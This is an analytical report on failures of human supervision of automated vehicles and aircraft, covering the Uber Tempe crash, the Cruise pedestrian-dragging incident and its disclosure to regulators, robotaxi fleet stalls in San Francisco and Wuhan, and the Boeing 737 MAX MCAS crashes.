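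Vasquez's lawyer argued that with nobody else in the car, a crash like this was bound to happen. The prosecutor said that her only job was to keep her eyes on the road. Both had a point. Vasquez broke a rule she knew about, and Uber had already caught 18 people breaking it and should have expected others to do the same.

### Why reliable automation is hard to watch

The NTSB treated Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to check a system too little because it usually works. It drew on research from several fields, including a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh with simulated industrial systems and a 2001 study of air traffic control by Metzger and Parasuraman. In this research, people were less complacent in simple tasks and worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom failed.

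Each improvement in the software makes the human backup less dependable. If a car makes one dangerous mistake in every 5,000 trips, an operator who makes 73 trips has about a 1.5 per cent chance of seeing even one, so she has little reason from experience to think that watching is necessary. But a fleet that makes 50,000 trips, as Uber's had on the crash route, would expose the public to about ten such mistakes.

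A control-room display is very different from the view through a windscreen, so this research is better evidence that complacency occurs than of how strong it is on the road. It also doesn't fully explain a 26.5-second look at a phone. Bainbridge's point that attention fades after half an hour hardly applies, since the car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes and Vasquez was doing something else rather than struggling to concentrate. Complacency probably contributed, because few people would watch television if they expected the car to make a dangerous mistake in the next minute.

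Human supervision is still useful in some conditions. It worked earlier on the same trip, when the car gave a clear alert and the operator had ample time to respond. None of Uber's 37 earlier incidents involved hitting a pedestrian, even though people often crossed in front of its cars. Operators probably helped prevent such collisions, although the record does not separate their interventions from the software's. In one incident, an operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, which was very likely better than hitting the oncoming vehicle.

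### What driver monitoring adds

When Uber resumed testing, it put a second person back in the car and cut the top speed from 45 to 25 mph, which shortens the braking distance by about 70 per cent. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

If that chime had sounded after three seconds on the night of the crash, Vasquez would have heard it about three seconds before impact. She would have had just under two seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake fully, which is possible but tight. Intervening earlier would have been more useful. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, seven of them for at least three seconds. The 26.5-second look came more than 23 minutes before the crash. A supervisor who received that report promptly could have called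 her and ended the trip.

Driver monitoring is only useful if it recognises inattention, as two fatal crashes in 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise showed. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways but requires them to keep watching the road. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, Ford cars using it hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. According to Reuters' *Safety Board to Hold Hearing on 2 Fatal Ford Crashes* (2026), investigators found that neither the driver nor the system braked or steered just before either impact.

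Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, reports that the NTSB blamed overreliance in both cases and found that the driver monitoring had failed to detect glances away from the road. The San Antonio driver was probably distracted by a navigation system, while the Philadelphia driver was drunk and using a phone. Ford replied that investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. Even if that is true, a system can work as designed and still fail to keep its driver attentive. Federal rules do not require systems like BlueCruise to record crash data, so it is difficult to know how often this happens.

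A newer case also involves stopped vehicles. In September 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, began investigating openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that all five crashes were collisions with stopped vehicles. The investigation has just begun, so the roles of the software and the drivers are still unknown.

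A camera that monitors the driver does little to help when the car fails to detect conditions it can't handle. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reports that NHTSA is examining whether Tesla's supervised self-driving feature fails to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility, and could seek a recall of 3.2 million cars. Even an attentive driver may see a hazard too late in fog, so an early alert matters more there than on a clear day.

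The person can also cause the danger. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving feature was on, but Condon reports that federal investigators found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Drivers need to be able to overrule faulty software, but that ability also let this driver reach more than 70 mph on a residential street. A limit on acceleration towards an obstacle might have helped, whether the command came from the software or the driver.

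## Robotaxis that stopped in the wrong way, 2023 to 2026

A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so it has no equivalent of the operator Uber relied on in Tempe. When its software can no longer drive normally, it has to bring the car to a safe state, which in practice means stopping somewhere. Stopping safely has proved difficult. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it. In 2025 and 2026, stationary robotaxis blocked streets in San Francisco and Wuhan.

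### Stopping in lane or pulling over

SAE J3016, the industry document that defines levels of driving automation, calls a driverless car's safe state the "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns against taking the name literally. The term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if a safer stop is available, and J3016 excludes safety from its scope. A car can meet the definition whether it is parked at a quiet kerb or stopped in the middle lane of a busy road.

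A robotaxi can stop in its lane with little more than working brakes, but other vehicles may then hit it or get stuck behind it. To pull over and clear the road, the car has to keep driving after something has gone wrong, relying on its sensors, steering and maps.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis in San Francisco, chose how a car should stop based partly on how much of its driving system still worked. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned after the 2023 crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the car's behaviour. Exponent's report includes Cruise's scale of "degraded states".

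| State | Condition of the car | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor fault, full driving ability | Carries on for the rest of the day |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, then returns for repair |
| 3 | Reduced driving performance | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually, steering away from places such as intersections |
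| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Brakes quickly and stops in its lane |

The scale makes sense, since a car should attempt less as it becomes less capable. After a collision, Cruise's cars followed a separate set of rules. The software estimated how severe the collision was, partly from what the car had hit and which side had taken the impact. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop if the collision was severe, or an "outermost lane stop", in which it moved to the edge of the road, if it was milder.

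### Cruise's second movement

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing 5th Street in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed in front of a Cruise car that was pulling away from the lights, then stopped in the next lane because of oncoming traffic. A Nissan hit her there at about 22 mph, and its driver later fled. She landed in front of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her.

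The Cruise car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the pedestrian. It stayed still for about a twentieth of a second, then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

Exponent traced the second movement to a software error about which part of the car had hit her. To locate an impact, the software checked where tracked objects had been just before it. The woman was so close that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, and the tracking data put her beside the car instead of in front of it. The software registered a side impact, treated the collision as less severe and chose the outermost lane stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have moved. But Cruise's digital map had the wrong label for the edge of the lane, and the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop.

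Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman treats it as an example of "functional insufficiencies", in which a design is inadequate for a situation even though nothing in it has broken.

A much cruder measurement, of wheel rotation, finally stopped the car. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, so one rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others, and the mismatch put the car into a degraded state in which it slowed to a halt. Koopman notes that without this response, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Her lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software never identified a person under the car.

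Experts disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan struck her. The claim about the software is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and a braking command as late as 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact, so the software had about two seconds to react. Cruise redacted much of the analysis, and the redacted parts may explain the discrepancy. Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived.

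The second movement is much harder to defend. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise's remote assistance staff were contractors in Arizona who could answer queries from the car but did not steer it continuously. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without their approval. Waiting ten seconds would at least have given someone a chance to look, and would have meant leaving a stationary car on a street with a 25 mph limit.

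### What Cruise left out

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had learned that the car had dragged the woman. Several of them met regulators and city officials that day, intending to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". One of the video's nine camera views showed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that poor internet connections had probably spoiled the video in three of the meetings. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in those meetings.

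The video did play properly for the city's transport, police and fire officials. They asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it, and had Cruise replay the video up to half a dozen times. Journalists saw only a shorter version that ended before the Cruise car hit her.

Cruise's written report that day to NHTSA, the federal regulator, also left out the second movement, although NHTSA had already received the full video. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the car's behaviour after the collision and Cruise's failure to disclose it.

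Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. The company recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty, Newsday reported. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

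Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. That finding deserves some caution because the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, also noted that the firm's report contained nothing about General Motors' internal discussions.

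The omission was a safety problem as well as a legal one. If one car's response to a collision has a design flaw, every car that runs the same software may have it too. To decide whether the rest of the fleet should keep driving, regulators needed to know what this car had done after it first stopped. The suspension came 22 days after the crash.

### Waymo's cars in the blackout

It would have been better for Cruise's car to wait for a person's approval after the crash. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, used a similar rule at traffic lights that had lost power. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars needed approval at once.

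The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also waits for remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes these confirmation requests as a precaution from its early deployment that had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that Saturday.

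Waymo (2026) gave its account of the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid robotaxi rides. The city's transport agency replied on behalf of the emergency services in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The following sequence draws on both documents.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Traffic lights begin to go dark |
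| 2:20 | Firefighters arriving at the substation have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 | Waymo begins returning cars to its depot because of power cuts at its own facilities |
| About 5:00 | Requests to remote assistance rise well above normal |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 | A dispatcher asks Waymo to move a car blocking a street near a fire, and is still on hold at 5:53 |
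| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | Reports of robotaxi problems reach their peak |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops, about two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and that Waymo logged as needing outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

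Neither side's figures measure the disruption exactly. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. City staff logged 42 incidents, compared with six the previous Saturday, but they were dealing with an emergency and probably missed many.

Remote assistance staff usually answer promptly. But once requests arrive faster than they can handle them, the backlog grows and each new car waits longer than the last. The stalled cars may also have created a feedback loop by adding to congestion, which could have made other cars stop and ask for help. The published figures can't show whether this effect was large.

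The rush of requests also slowed the hotline that emergency services use to get a car moved. Dispatchers called it 31 times, for more than two and a half hours in total, and spent most of that time on hold. The hotline should have been a backup for cars that remote assistance had not cleared, but the same event overloaded both, making this a common-mode failure.

Suspending the service stopped new trips but did not clear the cars already stuck in the road, which may be why the number of reports peaked after 5:55. An earlier suspension would have left fewer cars to get stuck, and Waymo had reason to consider one at 3 p.m., when the outage was already affecting its own buildings.

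Waymo also had an earlier warning about the hotline. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more information, so they send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described extra training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

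Reducing requests is probably better than hiring more people to answer them, since the extra staff would have little to do on a normal day. But it also means that cars go through some dark intersections without a human check. Whether that is safe depends on how often staff had been telling waiting cars not to go.

Outsiders have little basis for judging whether a similar backlog could form again. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that in January Waymo's representative cited trade secrets in refusing to tell the Commission how many cars had stalled. The company released the number of stops three weeks later. At the March hearing, it still would not say how many remote staff it had per car or how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

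The new alert and the blackout marker also deal with only one cause. On the Fourth of July weekend in 2026, Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of battery in the road. Clearing them took several hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026), which drew on news reports and social media posts. Remote assistance can't move a car with a flat battery, however quickly it responds. Waymo could have limited the disruption by sending cars away from the area while they still had enough charge.

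### A ring road in Wuhan

At around 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan began reporting that cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, had stopped in the road. Police said the next day that, according to a preliminary investigation, a "system malfunction" had halted more than 100 cars. They gave no further explanation and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*.

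"System malfunction" could mean, for example, a faulty update, a lost connection to a central server or a self-check that wrongly shut down working cars. These could all look the same from the street, but each would need a different repair. The breakdowns almost certainly shared a cause, because a hundred unrelated ones in one fleet on one evening would be extremely unlikely.

The share of the fleet that stopped is also unclear. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* put the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, while the Los Angeles Times put it in the hundreds. If most of the cars kept running, comparing their software and connections with those of the stalled cars should help engineers find the cause.

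For passengers, where the cars stopped mattered more than how many stopped. Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to get out. Elsewhere, one passenger saw a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes, but nobody came. The passenger pressed an SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and then got out alone. Staff may be able to reach one broken-down car in five minutes, but not a hundred cars that break down at the same time.

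If the cars on the ring road could still steer and detect traffic, pulling over would have been much safer, and stopping in lane was the opposite of Cruise's error. If they could not, stopping in lane may have been their only option.

### When a whole fleet stops

Stopping when uncertain is sensible for one car because traffic can usually get around it, but not when many cars stop at once. "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," Koopman said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

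Suppose an ambulance has to drive through ten of a district's 1,000 street blocks, and a stalled car makes a block impassable. If one car has stalled somewhere in the district, the ambulance has a 1 per cent chance of meeting it. If 100 cars have stalled on different blocks, it has about a 65 per cent chance of meeting at least one. The example exaggerates the danger, because an ambulance can often squeeze past or take another street. But with 100 stalled cars, the other streets may also be blocked, or full of drivers making the same detour.

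Trading firms had a similar effect when they paused together in the flash crash. Testing one car at a time would not reveal the problem.

A fleet is also most likely to need remote assistance in an emergency, when it is hardest to provide. The San Francisco outage affected mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). After a major earthquake, cars might lose contact with remote assistance entirely, and extra staff would not help.

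A car therefore needs a way to get clear of traffic when no answer comes. If it is only waiting for approval at a dark traffic light, it could move to the nearest clear kerb after a minute or so. But Cruise's crash shows why a car that has just hit something should stay where it is until a person has checked. The software would need to tell the two situations apart, which Cruise's did badly, so any sign of a recent impact should keep the car still.

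### Crash rates and current rules

These failures don't show that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers, and Cruise's record is too little evidence to show that its cars were safer. Cruise said the October 2023 crash caused the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving by its cars. With only one injury over that distance, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million.

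Other companies have driven much further. Waymo cites more than 100 million fully autonomous miles and says it has a record of improving road safety, although its post about the outage gives no crash rates. Baidu reports more than 190 million kilometres without a safety driver in the car. A fair comparison would also need the number of crashes, their severity and the rate for human drivers on similar roads.

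Even an excellent crash rate is little help in judging the risk of fleet-wide stops. A 40-minute ambulance delay could kill a patient without counting as a crash. Averages per mile can also hide a rare event that affects hundreds of cars on the same evening. Such events have more opportunities to occur as fleets spread. Waymo was in 15 American cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

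American rules cover part of the problem. NHTSA requires reports of crashes involving automated driving systems. California's Public Utilities Commission also collects data on stops of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help. But Waymo claims that data is confidential, so San Francisco cannot see where the company's cars stopped or for how long.

A California law, AB 1777, covers communication between robotaxi companies and emergency services, including electronic boundaries around emergency scenes. These boundaries can keep more cars from entering, but they cannot move a car that is already stuck. During the December blackout, the city sent two messages telling companies to avoid the area around a fire. A dispatcher was still on hold about a blocked street 21 minutes after the first message.

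San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that become more demanding as a fleet grows, and to make companies test those plans with local agencies. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that Missy Cummings, a researcher at George Mason University, has called for regulation of remote assistance. Waymo told the Commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues that the current rulemaking needed to address.

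The city's case for testing is strong, because Waymo's plan had worked in smaller outages but failed in a large one. A useful exercise would cut off remote assistance to a large group of cars, first in simulation and then on a closed site. Observers could count the cars that blocked a lane and time how long the company took to answer its hotline and remove those cars.

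## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and limits on what an automatic system may do

An airliner can't stop when something goes wrong, as a robotaxi can even if it picks a bad place, so its pilots must be able to overcome any automatic function that fails before they land. The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, could not overcome a function called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. The two crashes killed 346 people.

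### What MCAS was for

The MAX was an update of the 737 with larger engines. During design, Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. American rules did not allow the controls to get lighter as the aircraft approached a stall. Boeing also needed the MAX to handle so much like the previous 737 that pilots could switch to it without simulator training, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account of the first crash.

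Boeing's answer included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots raise the nose by pulling back on a control column, which moves hinged panels on the stabiliser. To avoid pulling constantly, they trim the aircraft by tilting the whole stabiliser with electric switches or a hand-turned wheel. Two cutout switches disconnect the electric motor, so that neither the pilots' electric trim switches nor any automatic system can move the stabiliser.

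MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS trimmed the nose down by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, over about nine seconds. A pilot could stop it with the electric trim switches. But if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS acted again, on the assumption that the pilot had fully undone its last movement.

The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, with no limit on the total. The stabiliser could tilt only 4.2 degrees nose-down from level, so two full activations could move it to the end of that range. Citigroup's limit on single orders had the same weakness, since it let through a basket of orders whose total far exceeded the limit.

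Two other features made a false activation dangerous. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. On earlier 737s, a pilot's most natural reaction, pulling back on the column, interrupted any electric trim that was pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled that interruption while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to trim the nose down while the pilot pulled up.

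### The crew that landed

On 28 October 2018 engineers in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air MAX that had been showing intermittent faults. The replacement was second-hand and read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company had miscalibrated it. The standard check after installation should have revealed the error. The engineer did not record the readings, and the photographs he later offered as proof of the check showed a different aircraft.

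That evening the aircraft left for Jakarta. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at lift-off and continued throughout the flight. The two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagreed. The captain gave control to the first officer, then compared the instruments and decided his own were wrong. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to trim the nose down, and the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told them the aircraft was diving.

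The captain turned off the electric trim after 3 minutes and 40 seconds, by which time MCAS had activated 12 times. When he turned it back on, the nose dropped again, so he turned it off and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta.

This success did not help the next crew. The captain's log entry mentioned the disagreeing displays and a warning light but omitted the stick shaker and the cutout switches, which he had returned to normal. Engineers cleaned some air lines and an electrical connector and released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m. KNKT considered the flight a serious incident that should have led to an investigation.

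A missing alert also made the cause harder to find. Boeing had intended every MAX to display a message when the two sensors disagreed, but a software error limited it to aircraft with an optional display, which about a fifth of airlines had chosen. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020. If the message had appeared, the crew would probably have reported it, and the engineers' instructions would then have required them to check the sensor readings.

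### Lion Air 610

The same aircraft took off from Jakarta shortly before 6:21 the next morning with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started again, and when the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain had the flaps extended again, which disabled MCAS. About two minutes later the crew retracted them without discussing it, and MCAS resumed. Their manuals did not explain the connection between the flaps and MCAS, because Boeing had left MCAS out of them.

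Over the next five minutes MCAS activated 21 times, about once every 15 seconds. The captain countered each activation with his trim switches and kept the aircraft under control. Meanwhile, the first officer was looking for and then working through the unreliable airspeed checklist, while answering a controller who gave the crew eight heading changes. The crew had reported a flight control problem but had not declared an emergency.

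The captain had mostly kept the trim above 5 on the cockpit's scale, where zero is as far nose-down as the stabiliser can go. The table uses the same scale. At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer trimmed in short bursts that did not undo what MCAS had done.

| Time | Trim movement | Position afterwards | First officer's pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 3.4 | |
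| 6:31:08 | First officer, 1 second | 3.5 | |
| 6:31:15 | MCAS, 3 seconds, then first officer, 1 second | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 6:31:19 | First officer, 4 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 6:31:27 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 6:31:36 | First officer, 2 seconds | 1.3 | |
| 6:31:43 | MCAS, 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb |

His pull eventually reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds the rules allow for a brief two-handed effort. The recording ended at about 6:31:55, as the aircraft dived into the sea.

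KNKT pointed to several earlier comments in the first officer's training record about difficulty handling the aircraft. But with the flaps up, MCAS also moved the stabiliser faster than the pilots' switches could. Earlier in the flight, the captain needed eight seconds of trim to undo six seconds of MCAS, so a pilot who trimmed for only as long as each activation lasted would have undone only part of it.

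### Ethiopian 302

On 7 November 2018 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, ordered a change to the MAX's flight manual. The new text described the repeated nose-down trim and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The order did not change MCAS, so safety still depended on pilots recognising the fault in time.

Four months later, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. Its reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right sensor's. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes what followed, based on the preliminary investigation. After the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly reversed it. Five seconds after he stopped trimming, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. He fully reversed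 this second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first.

The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim that could have reversed the remaining nose-down trim. The pilots had to keep pulling to stay level, and the engines stayed at take-off thrust, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The high thrust made their task harder because an out-of-trim aircraft takes more force to hold level at higher speed.

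About 32 seconds before impact, the data recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, so the crew had probably turned the trim back on, perhaps to raise the nose. Five seconds later MCAS activated again and the aircraft pitched down. All 157 people on board died.

The Denpasar crew survived without knowing that MCAS existed, while the Ethiopian crew crashed after Boeing had sent operators information about it. Two flights are too few to show how much that information helped, especially since the Denpasar crew had an extra pilot watching. But using the right switches did not save the Ethiopian flight, because the crew used them before the aircraft was back in trim.

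### Three seconds to respond

Before certification, Boeing classed a false MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four severity levels. As KNKT applies the standards, a major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one up to once in ten million, and a catastrophic one, which prevents safe flight and landing, up to once in a billion.

Boeing rated the hazard "major" because it expected the pilots to deal with the problem. Following FAA guidance, it assumed they would notice the stabiliser moving, respond within three seconds and trim away the extra force on the column. If the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser and use the cutout switches.

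The class then determined how reliable the system had to be. Using a rough estimate of the fleet's flying time, KNKT put the sensor's failure rate at one per million flight hours. That rate was acceptable for a failure classed as major but not for one classed as hazardous, which would generally have required a second sensor. In effect, Boeing was relying on the pilots instead of a second sensor. Because the failure was classed as major, Boeing also did not have to do two detailed analyses of what a single failed part could do.

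The calculation gave this substitute a failure rate of zero. KNKT notes that the probability analysis left out human error, even though designs often rely on the crew to deal with a failure. It is easy to see what a more realistic calculation would have required:

rate of crashes = rate of sensor failures × share of cases in which the pilots fail to recover

If the sensor fails once in a million hours, pilots must recover in at least 999 of 1,000 cases to keep crashes down to one in a billion hours. The MAX's sensor may have been more reliable than KNKT's estimate, which rests on a single failure. Boeing counted 25 stick-shaker activations around take-off, mostly from sensor failures, in more than 240 million hours of 737 flying, or about one in ten million hours. At that rate, pilots would still have to recover in 99 of 100 cases. They recovered in one of the three known flights with false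 MCAS activations.

The pilots were not especially slow. On Lion Air 610, the captain pulled back less than two seconds after the first activation began, but he did not use the trim switches until MCAS had finished its ten-second movement. He was responding to a heavy column, which he could relieve briefly by pulling back. The previous crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to realise that something was moving the stabiliser. A three-second allowance may be reasonable for a first reaction, but it is a poor guide to how long a diagnosis will take.

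The fault was hard to diagnose partly because the bad sensor also triggered the stick shaker and made the displays disagree. In Boeing's simulator tests, the stabiliser moved but none of those other warnings appeared, so the test pilots had one clear problem. An ordinary runaway stabiliser also moves continuously, whereas MCAS paused whenever the pilots trimmed, so its false activations looked different. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said there was a gap between the assumptions behind the certification and what these crews experienced.

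### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

When Boeing first assessed MCAS in 2012, the system could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed because the smaller movement had not been enough in flight tests. The limit at high speed stayed at about 0.65 degrees.

Boeing reviewed the hazard assessment and kept the same class, reasoning that the high-speed case was the most dangerous and had hardly changed. KNKT's report is inconsistent about whether Boeing tested the low-speed movement in a simulator. One part says that Boeing tried it and rated it minor, but the findings say that no test reached 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not test repeated activations. Its engineers and test pilots had discussed them and concluded that they were no worse than a single activation, because they expected the flight crew to undo each movement before the next.

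That conclusion would have been correct if the pilots had always fully reversed the system's trim input. If they undid only 1.5 of every 2.5 degrees, the aircraft would be one degree further out of trim after each activation. The larger limit left much less room for such errors. Moving the stabiliser from level to its nose-down stop would take seven uncorrected activations at 0.6 degrees, compared with two at 2.5 degrees.

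Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the increase and updated a description of the system. But it did not update the safety assessment of the stabiliser, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about it.

### What the three changes prevent

The MAX returned to service in late 2020 after a 20-month worldwide grounding, according to Flightradar24. In 2019, Boeing had described three changes to MCAS.

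MCAS now works only if both sensors agree. This prevents one bad sensor from triggering it and would very probably have prevented both crashes, since the sensors disagreed by 21 degrees in the first and 59 in the second. The software cannot tell which of the two sensors is wrong, but MCAS can stay off when they disagree because it only improves the aircraft's handling in unusual conditions. Many of an aircraft's automatic functions can be safely shut down in mid-air, even though the aircraft itself cannot. Comparing the sensors would not detect a common-mode failure that made both wrong by the same amount, such as a shared calibration error.

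MCAS can also activate only once in response to a false reading, which stops its movements from adding up. On the Lion Air flight, a single full activation from the stabiliser's position at the handover, 5.4, would have left it at 2.9. When the stabiliser did reach 2.9, the first officer was pulling with 65 pounds of force, which is heavy but within the limit for a short effort. This is only a rough guide to the benefit, because the force also depends on speed.

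The third change limits MCAS's total effect to what pilots can overcome with the column alone. It covers the case in which the sensor check fails and the pilots don't work out what is wrong. Holding the nose up might be tiring, but they can do it, and this gives them much more time to find the problem. This change seems the most valuable of the three for faults that nobody has foreseen, because it works no matter what triggered MCAS.

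None of these safeguards depends on a pilot recognising MCAS within three seconds. Boeing claimed that the changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident from ever happening again. That claim is too strong for any software, but all three safeguards would have to fail together to produce the same sequence.

### Pilots, regulators and the record since 2020

Investigators disagreed about how much the Ethiopian pilots contributed. Ethiopia's final report, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), named repeated MCAS inputs, triggered by the false sensor reading, as the probable cause. France's BEA (2023) accepted that analysis of MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance, particularly between the sensor failure and the first MCAS activation. The NTSB complained that the Ethiopian report left out evidence that a foreign object,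 most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. It also called the report's criticism of missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had supplied the information four months before the crash.

Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* accepted that design and certification mistakes had created the conditions for the crash, but regretted that the probe lost lessons by leaving out the pilots. The two concerns are compatible. A better-prepared crew might have reduced thrust and trimmed fully before using the cutout switches. But if a design needs nearly every crew to do this correctly while a stall warning shakes the control column, some crew will eventually fail.

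In March 2016, before either crash, Boeing proposed removing MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS ran in the background and that existing procedures covered any failure. The rules also exclude information from the manual about matters outside the crew's control. That reasoning made sense while MCAS worked, but pilots needed to know about the system when it failed. KNKT concluded that knowing about it would have improved the pilots' chances.

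KNKT also found that the FAA had not adequately supervised Boeing, whose employees carried out some certification work on the regulator's behalf. But Boeing's assumptions about pilots came from FAA guidance and were standard across the industry, so the FAA might have approved them even with closer supervision. For that reason, the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that a fault could set off, and to develop better ways of testing how pilots respond. It also wanted cockpit systems that point pilots to the most urgent action when several alerts appear at once.

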